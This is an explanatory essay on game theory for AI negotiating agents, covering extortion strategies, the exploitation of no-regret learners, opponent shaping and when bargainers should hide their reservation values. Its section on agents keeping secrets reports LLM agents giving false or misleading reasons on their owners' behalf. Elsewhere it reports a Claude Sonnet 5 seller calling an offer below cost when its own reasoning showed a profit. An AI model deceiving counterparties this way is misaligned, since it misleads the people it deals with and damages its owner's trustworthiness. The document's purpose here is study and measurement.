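P is the payoff from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor, which was 7 in the car example. Press and Dyson mostly use payoffs of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. For χ = 3, one such strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

| What happened in the last round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
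|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the rival cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Against a rival that always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in 4. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73, while the rival averages 7 × 3/11 = 1.91. Their gains over mutual defection are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one. A higher χ raises the extortioner's best score, though never above 4.33, and lowers the rival's score towards 1, where the rival has no reason to cooperate.

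The extortioner gets these scores only if the rival comes to cooperate fully. Press and Dyson simulated a rival that makes small changes to its policy whenever they raise its own score. With χ = 5, the rival ended up cooperating fully in all ten runs they show, with the extortioner scoring 3.94 and the rival 1.59. They didn't prove that this always happens.

The extortioner needs to know only whether its opponent simply adjusts its play to raise its own score, not what the opponent's current policy is. An opponent that understands it is being extorted can refuse to cooperate, lowering both scores, until the extortioner settles for a smaller extortion factor χ. That can work only if the extortioner notices and is willing to change. So an agent is better off if others think it might hold out, and an extortioner that has read the agent's learning rule may know that it won't.

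Extortion also has limits. When two extortioners meet, each gets 1, because they can't both gain several times as much as the other unless neither gains anything above 1. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that any advantage such players get from recognising their opponents is short-lived, because the opponents evolve to counter it. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that does well across all of them, so recognising the other player would help in choosing a strategy.

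### Selling to a buyer whose learning rule is known

Companies that bid for advertising slots often use software that learns which bids are profitable. Much of this software aims for low *regret*, the difference between what the best single action would have earned over the whole period and what the learner earned. A *no-regret* algorithm's average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time. This seems safe because the algorithm does about as well as the best fixed bid, whatever the seller does.

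*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how much a seller can still take from a no-regret buyer. The result covers *mean-based* algorithms, which nearly always choose the action with the best total payoff so far. These include the standard algorithms EXP3 and multiplicative weights.

In their example, stated in dollars, a seller offers one advertising slot in each of 1,200 rounds. The slot is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half of the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter of them and $1 in the remaining quarter. The buyer knows the value each time, and its software keeps a separate record for each value. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most $300, for example by charging 25 cents every time.

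Instead, the seller gives the slot away for the first 600 rounds and then charges $1 to anyone who bids high. When the slot is worth $1, the buyer has no reason to stop bidding high. When it is worth 50 cents, the record shows a surplus from bidding high that grew by 50 cents a round while the slot was free and now shrinks by 50 cents a round, so it lasts until the end. When it is worth 25 cents, the surplus grew by 25 cents a round but shrinks by 75 cents, so it runs out after 200 more rounds. The seller collects $200 in those 200 rounds. In the last 400 rounds, the buyer pays $1 about half the time, which brings in another $200, for a total of $400, a third more than the best fixed price would earn.

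With more bidding options and carefully timed prices, the seller can get arbitrarily close to the full $600 that the slots are worth to the buyer. The seller can do this without knowing how often each value comes up. A buyer whose learning rule is known to be of this type therefore can't protect itself by hiding its valuations.

The software looks foolish only in hindsight, because during the game a run of high prices might be temporary. The buyer can hold the seller to $350 in this example by never bidding above the slot's value. A better learning rule removes the problem. When the slot was worth 50 cents, the buyer would have done better to bid as it did when the slot was worth 25 cents, and stop bidding high after round 800. Braverman and colleagues built an algorithm that also keeps this kind of regret low. Against it, the seller can't earn noticeably more than it would by charging the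 best fixed price.

### The same trick in other games

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extended these results from sales to games in general. It compares what a rival earns with the *Stackelberg value*, the most a player could get by publicly committing to a policy and letting the other side choose its best response. Under mild conditions, a rival that knows the game can earn almost this much per round against any no-regret learner. It can sometimes earn more against a mean-based learner. In each cell of the paper's example, the rival's payoff comes first and the learner's second, and ε is a very small positive number.

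| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival plays Top** | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Rival plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The rival wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but if the rival commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle.

So the rival plays Top for the first half of the game. The learner settles on Left, and its record shows that Middle would have lost 1 in every round. Then the rival switches to Bottom for good, and Left's total soon falls behind. Middle now gains 1 a round, but it needs the whole second half to make up its earlier losses, so the learner spends nearly all of that time on Right, whose total is zero. The rival earns 2 a round in the second half, or 1 a round over the whole game.

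The learner ends with almost no regret, because no single action would have done better overall, but it would have done better to play Middle whenever it played Right. A *no-swap-regret* algorithm also keeps this second kind of regret low, and against it the rival gets no more than the Stackelberg value. The same limit applies to every no-regret learner with only two actions, and to every no-regret learner in a game where the two payoffs add up to a constant. In a zero-sum game like the one with the guard, a rival therefore gains nothing in the long run from knowing that the other side uses such a rule. The danger is in games where the two sides' interests partly overlap, as in most commercial deals.

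Outside the auction setting, the rival in these results also has to know the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) proved in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that, without this knowledge, no method gets the Stackelberg value from every no-regret learner, even if the rival has narrowed the payoffs down to two possibilities. Some learners can keep their regret low without revealing through their actions which possibility is true. But a rival that knew enough about how the learner updates its policy could work out the payoffs from the learner's behaviour and then steer it. They showed this for two families of algorithms and note that most existing no-regret algorithms behave in similar ways. An owner who wants to hide her agent's payoffs should therefore hide its learning rule as well.

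The best plan against a learner may be too hard to compute. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) gives a hardness proof of this kind. This offers the learner only limited protection, because in both examples above the rival profited by changing its behaviour once, halfway through.

### Opponent shaping

In these examples a person designed the manipulation. Opponent shaping is the attempt to have agents learn it themselves. The best-known method is LOLA, from 2018, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". An ordinary learner adjusts its own parameters θ₁ to raise its expected payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the opponent's parameters θ₂ were fixed. LOLA instead raises

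V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step, which itself depends on θ₁.

In the repeated car sale, if the buyer's agent doesn't yet respond to cooperation, an ordinary learner acting for the seller learns to defect, because cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 and brings nothing back. LOLA also takes into account how the buyer's agent will learn. Cooperating lowers the buyer's payoff by 1, and the seller's cooperation in return raises it by 2. The buyer's agent will therefore learn to cooperate if the seller's agent's probability of cooperating is more than 50 percentage points higher after the buyer's agent cooperates than after it defects. In the original experiments, two LOLA agents learned to cooperate through tit for tat, in which each copies the other's last move, while two ordinary learners ended up defecting.

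The same calculation can lead to extortion, since a gap of 60 points is enough to make the buyer's agent cooperate and leaves the seller with 2.4. M-FOS, a method from 2022, learned an extortion strategy like Press and Dyson's against ordinary learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, without having the strategy built in. It plays against the opponent through a whole course of learning, starts again with a fresh copy, and learns by trial and error which behaviour scores best over the full course, so it doesn't need the opponent's learning rule as a formula.

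ShapeLLM, from 2025, adapts this approach to language models. In small repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and matching pennies, LLM agents steered other LLM agents that were still learning towards outcomes that favoured themselves. In games where both sides wanted to coordinate, shaping helped both. An LLM agent with fixed weights doesn't learn in this sense, though one that keeps notes on past deals might be steered in a similar way.

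All of this requires either a good model of how the agent learns or many copies of the agent to practise on, and a rival who has the agent's code and training set-up has both.

### Hiding a flaw or repairing it

Hiding a flaw gives only temporary protection, because a rival can detect the flaw in play. The defender in the earlier example guards the warehouse with probability 0.6 instead of 0.75. An attacker who records where the guard turns up needs about forty nights before the gap is twice the sampling error. Secrecy saves the defender up to 0.45 a night during that time, or about 18 in total, and nothing afterward. Against an attacker who knows the odds, correcting them saves her 0.45 every night for as long as the game lasts.

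In larger games, secrecy can last much longer. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, writes that opponent modelling has so far had "quite limited" success in such games, which include poker. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many strong players used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either flaw before them. After that, the flaws could not be made secret again, and other people soon used the ring against several other Go programs.

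Repairs to Go programs have been less permanent than the objection assumes. Protecting a program against a known attacker took little computing power. Finding new attackers to train against took far more, 18 times as much as the defending in the nine-round defence of Tseng and colleagues. Until someone can search for flaws with much less computing power, the owner of a large neural-network agent should repair the flaws she knows about and still has a reason to keep rivals from practising on a copy.

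A learning rule is easier to repair than a flawed policy, because the better rules come with proven guarantees. A buyer can't reliably hide that it uses a mean-based algorithm, since a seller can test for one by giving away some slots, raising the price and seeing whether the buyer keeps paying. A buyer that switches to the algorithm Braverman and colleagues designed can tell the seller exactly how it learns, and the seller still can't do noticeably better than charge the best fixed price.

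## Why bargainers hide their reservation values

An owner can replace an exploitable policy or learning rule with a better one and then let rivals read it, but she can't do this with a reservation value. The buyer in the car sale would pay $14,000 if he had to, and improving his agent doesn't change that, so he can only keep the seller from finding out.

### A seller who names one price

Suppose a seller offers a software licence that costs her nothing to supply. She names one price, and the buyer takes it or leaves it. She knows only that the licence's value to him, v, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 (in thousands of dollars). If she asks p, he buys whenever v is at least p, which happens with probability 1 − p, so she expects to earn p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

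The buyer gains v − 1/2 if his value is above 1/2 and nothing otherwise, which averages 1/8. Together, the buyer and seller expect 3/8. If the buyer always got the licence, the total would be 1/2, because the licence is worth 1/2 to him on average and costs nothing to supply. A quarter of that total, 1/8, is lost because buyers who value the licence at less than 1/2 don't buy it.

If the seller can read the buyer's value, she asks for exactly v and sells every time.

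| | Seller expects | Buyer expects | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value hidden** | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **Value readable** | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Trade is now fully efficient, but the buyer gains nothing from it, so he hides his value. Half of the seller's extra 1/4 comes from new sales, and the other half comes from buyers who would have bought anyway and now pay more. Buyers with the highest values benefit most from secrecy. A buyer with a value of 0.9 saves 0.4 by hiding it, while one with a value of 0.3 saves nothing because he wouldn't have bought at a price of 1/2.

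The buyer can't protect himself by claiming a low value. If "it's only worth 0.3 to me" brought the price down, every buyer would say it, so the seller has no reason to believe it. A copy of his agent, including its briefing, is more dangerous to him in the seller's hands because she doesn't have to rely on what anyone tells her.

Whether knowing v helps the seller also depends on who makes the offer. If the buyer named the price, he would offer next to nothing, and she would accept even if she knew v exactly, because any payment is better than no sale.

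### When both sides have a value to hide

In most deals the seller has a secret too. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a game in which the buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they don't trade. Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are independent and both uniform between 0 and 1. One equilibrium is then:

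buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12

seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4

A buyer with a value of 0.9 bids 0.68. If the seller's cost is 0.1, she asks 0.32 and they trade at 0.50. If her cost is 0.7, she asks 0.72 and they don't trade, although a trade would have created a gain of 0.2.

To see why the buyer shades his bid, suppose he starts by bidding his full 0.90 and considers 0.89 instead. The only deals he loses are those where the ask lies between the two, and there he would have paid nearly 0.90 for something worth 0.90 to him. In every other deal, the price falls by half of the 0.01. So he should go lower. As he does, each lost deal costs him more and there are fewer deals left on which to save, until the two effects balance. With the seller's formula above, her asks are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12, and a bid of b balances the two effects when

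v − b = (b − 1/4)/2

This gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12. The seller raises her ask for the same reason.

If both made honest offers, each would expect to gain 1/12, or about 0.083, compared with only 0.070 in the equilibrium. But if the seller asks exactly her cost, the buyer's best response is to bid two thirds of his value, which raises his expected gain to 0.111 and cuts hers to 0.037. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both would be better off if they were both honest, but either would lose by being the only honest one.

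The two formulas together imply that trade happens only if v − c is at least 1/4. The gap d = v − c has density 1 − d for positive d, so the expected surplus is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. If the buyer and seller traded whenever v exceeded c, the expected surplus would be 1/6, so they get about 84% of what is possible. They miss 7/16 of the worthwhile deals, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

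Some of the game's other equilibria are much worse. If the buyer always bids 0 and the seller always asks 1, they never trade, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes uncountably many equilibria, with efficiencies ranging from the best achievable down to zero. People seem to avoid the bad equilibria. In eight experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, human subjects captured a large part of the possible gains, and their offers broadly resembled the straight-line formulas above.

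### No bargaining procedure avoids the loss

One might hope that better rules, such as more rounds or a clever mediator, would save the lost deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that they can't save all of them. Their theorem is about one seller with a single indivisible object and one buyer, who are both risk-neutral. The two values are independent, and each side knows its own value but only the probability distribution of the other's. Each value can fall anywhere within some interval, and the two intervals overlap. No procedure then has all four of these properties:

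- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never when he values it less (efficiency).
- Neither side can gain by acting as if its value were different (incentive compatibility).
- Each side expects at least to break even, whatever its own value turns out to be (individual rationality).
- No outsider puts in money.

The theorem covers haggling of any length and in any language. A mediator could reproduce any equilibrium of a bargaining game by asking both sides for their values in confidence and then playing as each would have played. If a buyer could gain by lying to this mediator, he could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, so it wasn't an equilibrium. So it is enough to study mediators to whom both sides tell the truth.

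The uniform case shows why the four properties conflict. A buyer with a value of 0.81 can behave as if it were 0.80. He then gets the same deals at the same prices as a 0.80 buyer, and gains 0.01 more on each. If trade is efficient, a 0.80 buyer gets a deal with probability 0.80, so the 0.81 buyer must expect to gain at least 0.008 more than the 0.80 buyer, or he will pretend. These small steps add up from 0 to v, so a buyer with value v must expect to gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The seller could pretend to have a higher cost, so by the same reasoning she must expect at least 1/6 on average. Together they must expect at least 1/3, but efficient trade creates an average gain of only 1/6.

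An outsider would have to supply the other 1/6, which is as much as the trade itself is worth. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that without a subsidy, no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game does better in the uniform case than Chatterjee and Samuelson's straight-line offers, which yield a surplus of 9/64. Two agents that always reported their values honestly could beat this, but each owner would have a reason to replace her agent with one that shades its reports. A profit-maximizing broker makes things worse, because he allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. This halves the possible surplus, and he keeps half of what is left.

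The theorem depends on its conditions. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, with equal chances. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade and no others. A fixed price also works if the range of possible costs doesn't overlap the range of possible values, for example if everyone knows that the seller would take $12,500 and the buyer would pay $13,500. *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, from an open economics textbook, adds that the result can change if the two sides' information is correlated, and can fail if the goods come in continuous quantities.

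When values can be verifiably disclosed, a procedure no longer needs the second property, incentive compatibility. If the seller can check the buyer's value, a buyer with a value of 0.81 can't pass for one with a value of 0.80, so he doesn't need to be offered extra profit to be truthful. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, use this to show that agents with strong enough powers of disclosure and commitment can reach efficient outcomes that the theorem otherwise rules out. In the uniform case, for example, the two sides could trade whenever v exceeds c, at the midpoint of their true values. Each side's expected gain would then rise from 0.070 to 0.083, although buyers with values above about 0.85 would still do better if both sides' values stayed hidden.

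Individual rationality remains an obstacle, however. The buyer in the licence example had no reason to agree to disclosure, even though it was perfectly verifiable, because the seller was free to use the number against him. The midpoint rule helps him only if she is bound to it before he reveals anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that current systems could not yet make such arrangements.

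### What exposure costs language-model negotiators

LLM agents don't necessarily bargain as these models predict. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten LLMs on games much like the ones above. In the bargaining game, the seller's cost and the buyer's value lay between 20 and 100, and a profitable deal was always possible. Copies of the same LLM played both sides. In one condition the agents knew only that some price would suit both, and in another they knew both numbers. The researchers put this information in the prompts, so the results show how much an agent loses when its reservation value is exposed, not how often that happens.

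When the limit is two messages, one agent names a price and the other accepts or rejects it, as in the licence example. The table gives the seller's average share of the gains when GPT-5.1 played both sides and reached a deal.

| | Agents know only that a deal is possible | Agents know both values |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller names the price** | 68.8% | 97.3% |
| **Buyer names the price** | 27.4% | 0.4% |

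This is close to the theoretical result in which the side that names the price takes everything. The researchers also tried telling only the seller both sides' limits. In two-message games where the seller went first, all ten models gained more as sellers than when both sides knew only that a deal was possible. When the buyer went first, nine of the ten gained the same or less. The comparison is imperfect because the buyer no longer knew that a deal was possible. So knowing the other side's limit mainly helps an agent that makes the decisive offer.

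Most models split the gains more evenly in longer conversations. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal from 0, where one side takes all the gains, to 1 for an equal split. When both values were known, going from two messages to six raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.92 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 0.06 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol. Strict game theory doesn't predict this, because the agent that goes first in a six-message game also makes the last offer and could still demand nearly everything. Grok 4.7's sellers did roughly that, taking 98.7% of the gains when they went first and 17.4% when they went second. An owner whose limit has leaked may therefore lose very little or almost everything, depending on which model the other side uses.

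Knowing both values also produced more deals. With four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70% to 93%, while the average score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. As in the licence example, there was more trade, but one side got little from it.

Secrecy should do the most damage when the possible gain from a deal is small, and some evidence supports this. In six-message games between different models, where a failed deal scores 0, every pairing scored higher with full information when the two reservation values were at most 15 apart, by 8 to 78 points out of 100. When the values were more than 35 apart, the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 scored 13 to 28 points lower with full information.

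In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 failed to reach a deal with a GPT-5.1 buyer whose value was 26.6. Each knew only its own number. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26. The seller said 25 was below its cost, although it had just calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning. It then rejected 26, and both got nothing. Rejecting the last offer was a mistake. But when values are spread over a range of 80, even the best equilibrium produces no trade if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by less than 20, and here the difference was 4.2.

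### Full information can also prevent trade

Exposing reservation values doesn't always make trade efficient, though it does in the licence example. Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest ask, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask. When the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains. When they knew every value and cost exactly, it achieved 64.1%. Nine of the ten models did worse with exact knowledge, including Grok 4.7, which fell from 97.4% to 62.1%.

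Bargaining went wrong because, with exact information, sellers in every model asked for more above their costs and buyers in nine models bid further below their values. If the seller knows that the buyer would pay up to 80, and the buyer knows that the seller's cost is 30, the seller is tempted to ask for nearly 80 and the buyer to bid little more than 30. Any price between 30 and 80 could be an equilibrium if both aimed at it, but they had no chance to agree on one. When only one side had the exact numbers, that side took a larger share of the gains in all four models tested.

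Keeping everything secret also has a downside, which grows with the number of things to settle. In a barter game with two kinds of goods, GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the possible gains with a ranking of the other side's preferences, but 90.8% with exact values. With ten kinds of goods, exact values helped nine of the ten models, raising GPT-5.1 from 63.8% to 80.4%, for example, and made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol. The agents needed the detail to find out which exchanges were worth making.

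The researchers also told a third copy of the model to mediate and maximise the total gain. When it knew both sides' exact values, it proposed trades that came close to the maximum. But the researchers had supplied those values, and the difficulty Myerson and Satterthwaite identified is that self-interested owners wouldn't reveal them truthfully.

### How limits get out

Designers of negotiation tests now routinely expect agents to hide their own reservation values and try to work out the other side's. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), for example, instructs the buyer's agent to infer the seller's hidden characteristics from her prices and language, and never to reveal its own reservation price.

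Agents sometimes reveal a secret when a rival asks for it, as in Li and Shi's tests, but they can also reveal one by following instructions. In the car sale, the seller's agent has a $12,000 minimum and is told to end the conversation politely if the buyer offers less than $11,500. The test counts both figures as secrets, but an agent that follows the instruction reveals the second one by leaving. A buyer with a copy of the agent could find that figure in a few minutes by lowering his offer until the copy ends the conversation.

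*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) studies how a rival can work out an agent's private limit from its offers alone. In the paper's example, Alice's agent negotiates a health insurance premium with a private budget of $3,000. Encryption doesn't protect the budget, because the rival can infer it from how the agent behaves. The paper proposes adding calibrated randomness to the agent's offers. This made the rival's inferences 43% to 50% less accurate than against an unprotected agent, and 90.4% of negotiations still succeeded.

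Hints in conversation can also reveal a reservation value. *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of privacy in negotiations among several agents, counts such hints as partial leaks because a capable rival can infer the rest.

Sometimes an agent announces its limit. In Anthropic's marketplace, one participant's agent advertised for a bicycle and wrote that it had "up to $100" to spend. This revealed less than it seems to, because all 69 participants had a $100 budget, but sellers did learn that the agent might spend all of it on a bike. A seller's agent suggested about $75 for a broken folding bike, and the two agents settled on $65.

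In another run of the same market, the same seller sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The seller's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in the first case and on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in the second. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Anthropic didn't measure whether agents gave away their limits, so nobody knows how much of this gap came from such leaks.

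The owners would have had trouble noticing a worse deal. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated the Opus agents' deals at 4.05 and the Haiku agents' deals at 4.06. An owner usually sees one price and has nothing to compare it with, so an agent that leaks her reservation value could lose her money for a long time before she noticed.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively is not a reliable substitute for hiding its reservation value. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition in which people entered prompts for negotiating agents. Agents whose prompts stressed dominance claimed more value in the deals they reached, but warmth was a crucial factor in success. Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from asking prices that were about $26 higher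 on average, and an agent can ask for more without being rude.

### What happens when an agent must keep a secret

The obvious precaution is to tell the agent explicitly what to keep secret. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) measures how well this works and what else it changes. The setting is a simulated office rather than a price negotiation, but the agents face a similar problem: they try to get something for their owners without saying why, while other agents keep asking.

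Four employees let their agents divide the work for a project. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, must take different tasks, one of which involves working with Bob. Both have told colleagues in private messages that they avoid him because of past harassment, and their agents can read those messages. Another agent runs the discussion and asks any agent that turns down a task what the actual obstacle is. That agent can give a false or misleading reason, reveal the real one, refuse to explain, or accept the task.

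The researchers ran seven open-weight models ten times at each of three levels of instruction, with 140 agents per level. When the instructions didn't mention confidentiality, 71% of the agents revealed that their owner wanted to avoid Bob. A general instruction not to reveal or hint at private matters reduced this to 29%, and a strong, specific instruction reduced it to 1%.

However, the agents also misled the others more often. The share that made no false or misleading statement fell from 38% without an instruction to 20% with the general one and 21% with the strong one. Under the general instruction, 135 agents tried to keep their owner away from Bob. Of these, 41 made false claims, such as that Alice was well prepared for the other task, and 66 more presented a true but secondary consideration as the real reason. Adding "never lie on Alice's behalf" to the strong instruction made no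 clear difference, as 30 in 100 agents made false claims with it and 28 in 100 without it.

Of the two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to reveal the secret, and 11 of its 20 agents said nothing deceptive. Claude Opus 5 rarely revealed it but often misled. An owner who cares about her reputation as well as her price should therefore test whether an agent reveals secrets and whether it misleads.

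Only 16 of the 70 runs under the general instruction ended with a valid division of the work. Most of the agents held out until time ran out. As in the lost trade of Myerson and Satterthwaite, they couldn't compare their reasons, but the situation isn't quite the same because either Alice or Carol had to accept what she wanted to avoid.

Taraz and colleagues read the reasoning of 38 agents that revealed the secret and found that the trigger was always procedural, such as an approaching deadline, a proposed coin flip or a direct yes-or-no question. Seldom had someone outwitted the agent. Many agents checked their message for names before posting it, but not for what a reader could infer from it. A price negotiator could similarly reveal its floor without stating it, by answering "no" to $11,900 and "yes" to $12,000.

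The instructions also protected some secrets better than others. Alice had told a colleague privately that she was unprepared for the task her agent was claiming. Even under the strong instruction, 16% of agents revealed this kind of fact, and none of those agents treated it as confidential. This is probably partly because the instructions were mainly about messages concerning other colleagues. A seller who wants her agent to hide both her lowest price and her hurry to sell should name both in the briefing.

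## What hidden information is worth and how using it reveals it

Knowing the lowest price the seller will accept helps the seller's agent only if the agent acts on it, but its answers to offers can then reveal that price. The same is true of any secret that affects what an agent should do. An agent that acts on the secret profits now, but a rival who is watching can infer the secret and use it in later rounds. The agent can avoid revealing the secret by ignoring it, but then it gains nothing from knowing it.

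Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the best compromise for zero-sum games in the 1960s. Renault (2008) describes their model in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. Chance picks one of several possible games, called states, for two players. Both know the odds, but only one learns the result. They then play that same game repeatedly. After each round, both see what the other did, but the uninformed player doesn't see the payoffs, which could reveal the state. Each wants the highest average payoff over a very long run.

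### A secret that an agent should never use

Suppose a defender guards a warehouse and an office. Her client keeps valuable stock in one of them and hasn't told her which. An attacker has learned from an insider where the stock is. Each night he raids one building and gains 1 if the stock is there and the guard is not. The client restocks every morning. The defender finds out which building he raided, but not what he took.

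| | Stock in warehouse, guard at office | Stock in warehouse, guard at warehouse | Stock in office, guard at office | Stock in office, guard at warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker raids the warehouse** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Attacker raids the office** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At first, the defender thinks the stock is equally likely to be in either building. If the attacker goes straight to it on the first night, he gains 1/2 on average, because she has to guess where to put the guard. But she learns from his choice where the stock is and guards that building from then on, so he gains nothing more. If he instead chooses a building by coin toss each night, he gains 1/4 a night on average wherever the guard is, and she learns nothing. Over 100 nights, he expects to gain 25 by tossing the coin and 0.5 by using his secret.

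Let p be the probability that the stock is in the warehouse, and u(p) the value of the one-night game in which nobody uses the secret. Averaged over the two states, the payoff is p for raiding an unguarded warehouse, 1 − p for raiding an unguarded office, and 0 otherwise. The attacker's best mixed strategy is to raid the warehouse with probability 1 − p, which gives u(p) = p(1 − p).

Aumann and Maschler proved that the informed player's long-run average payoff is cav u(p), where cav u is the smallest concave function that lies on or above u. A function is concave if a straight line between two points on its graph never runs above the graph. With two states, cav u looks like a string stretched tightly over the graph of u. The graph of p(1 − p) is an arch, so the string touches it everywhere. Therefore cav u(1/2) = u(1/2) = 1/4, and the attacker can do no better in the long run than toss the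 coin.

If both sides know when the game will end, he can use the secret at the end. With two nights, his best plan is to toss a coin on the first and go to the stock on the second, which gives an expected total of 0.75. Going to the stock on the first night would give him only 0.5.

### A secret that an agent can use openly

With a minus sign in front of every payoff in the table, the informed player could be a delivery company that sends a van down one of two roads each night. A robber can ambush vans on only one of the roads. The company knows which one, but the robber doesn't. The company loses 1 if the van takes that road while the robber is waiting there.

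If the company ignored what it knows, it would lose p(1 − p) a night on average, or 1/4 when the two roads are equally likely to be the dangerous one. But it can take the safe road every night and lose nothing. The robber soon works out which road that is, but knowing it doesn't help him. The graph of u(p) = −p(1 − p) is at 0 at both ends and dips below 0 between them, so the string runs straight across at 0, and cav u(1/2) = 0. The company should therefore use its information fully from the first night.

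### A secret to reveal in part

In the third example, the rival can guess the state or decline to guess. He loses 4 if he guesses wrong and nothing if he guesses right. If he declines, the informed player gains 2 when her action fits the state (Top in state a, Bottom in state b) and loses 2 otherwise.

| | Rival guesses b | Rival guesses a | Rival declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State a, she plays Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
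| **State a, she plays Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **State b, she plays Top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **State b, she plays Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the two states are equally likely. If her actions reveal the state, he guesses correctly from then on and she earns 0. If she ignores the state, he declines to guess, her action fits the state half the time, and she again averages 0.

The informed player can get a payoff of 1 per round by revealing part of what she knows. At the start, she picks an action at random, with odds that depend on the state, and then plays it in every round.

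| | Probability of Top | Probability of Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **State a** | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| **State b** | 1/4 | 3/4 |

When the rival sees Top, he can work out how likely state a now is:

(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4

If he guesses a, he is wrong a quarter of the time and pays 1 on average. Declining also costs him 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1 on average, and guessing b costs him 3. When he sees Bottom, the probability he assigns to state a falls to 1/4, and his best choice again costs 1. He can do no better even if he knows the odds of the lottery in advance.

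These odds come from the shape of u, which rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1/4, falls to 0 at p = 1/2, rises to 1 again at p = 3/4, and returns to 0 at p = 1. The string runs flat between the two peaks at height 1, so cav u(1/2) = 1. The lottery moves the rival's belief from the dip at 1/2 to one of the peaks, where the informed player can ignore the state and still earn 1.

An informed player can produce any set of beliefs in this way, as long as they average out to the prior p, the probability the rival first gave to state a. If she wants the rival to raise or lower that probability to q, and wants this to happen with overall probability λ, she sends the matching signal with probability λq/p in state a and λ(1 − q)/(1 − p) in state b. Here λ is 1/2, q is 3/4 and p is 1/2, so she plays Top with probability 3/4 in state a.

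With even odds between the states, the three examples have these long-run values for the informed player:

| | Neither side knows the state | Only the informed player knows | Both know |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stock in one of two buildings** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Van on one of two roads** | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Rival who may guess** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The attacker gains nothing in the long run from knowing where the stock is, but he would lose 1/4 a night if the defender found out. For the delivery company, the information is worth 1/4 a night, but keeping it secret is worth nothing. In the guessing game, both the information and its secrecy are worth 1. An owner deciding how much to spend protecting her agent's briefing should compare the last two columns, which show what she would lose if a rival read it.

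### Why the informed player can't get more

The upper limit exists because the defender's belief can move only so much. In the stock example, she revises her belief after each raid, but her expected belief tomorrow always equals her belief today. Her belief is also a probability, so it has to stay between 0 and 1. Together, these constraints mean that the squares of all her revisions add up to at most p(1 − p) on average, however long the game lasts. Her belief therefore hardly moves in most rounds of a long game. In those rounds the attacker is hardly using his secret, so he can't earn much more than u at her current belief.

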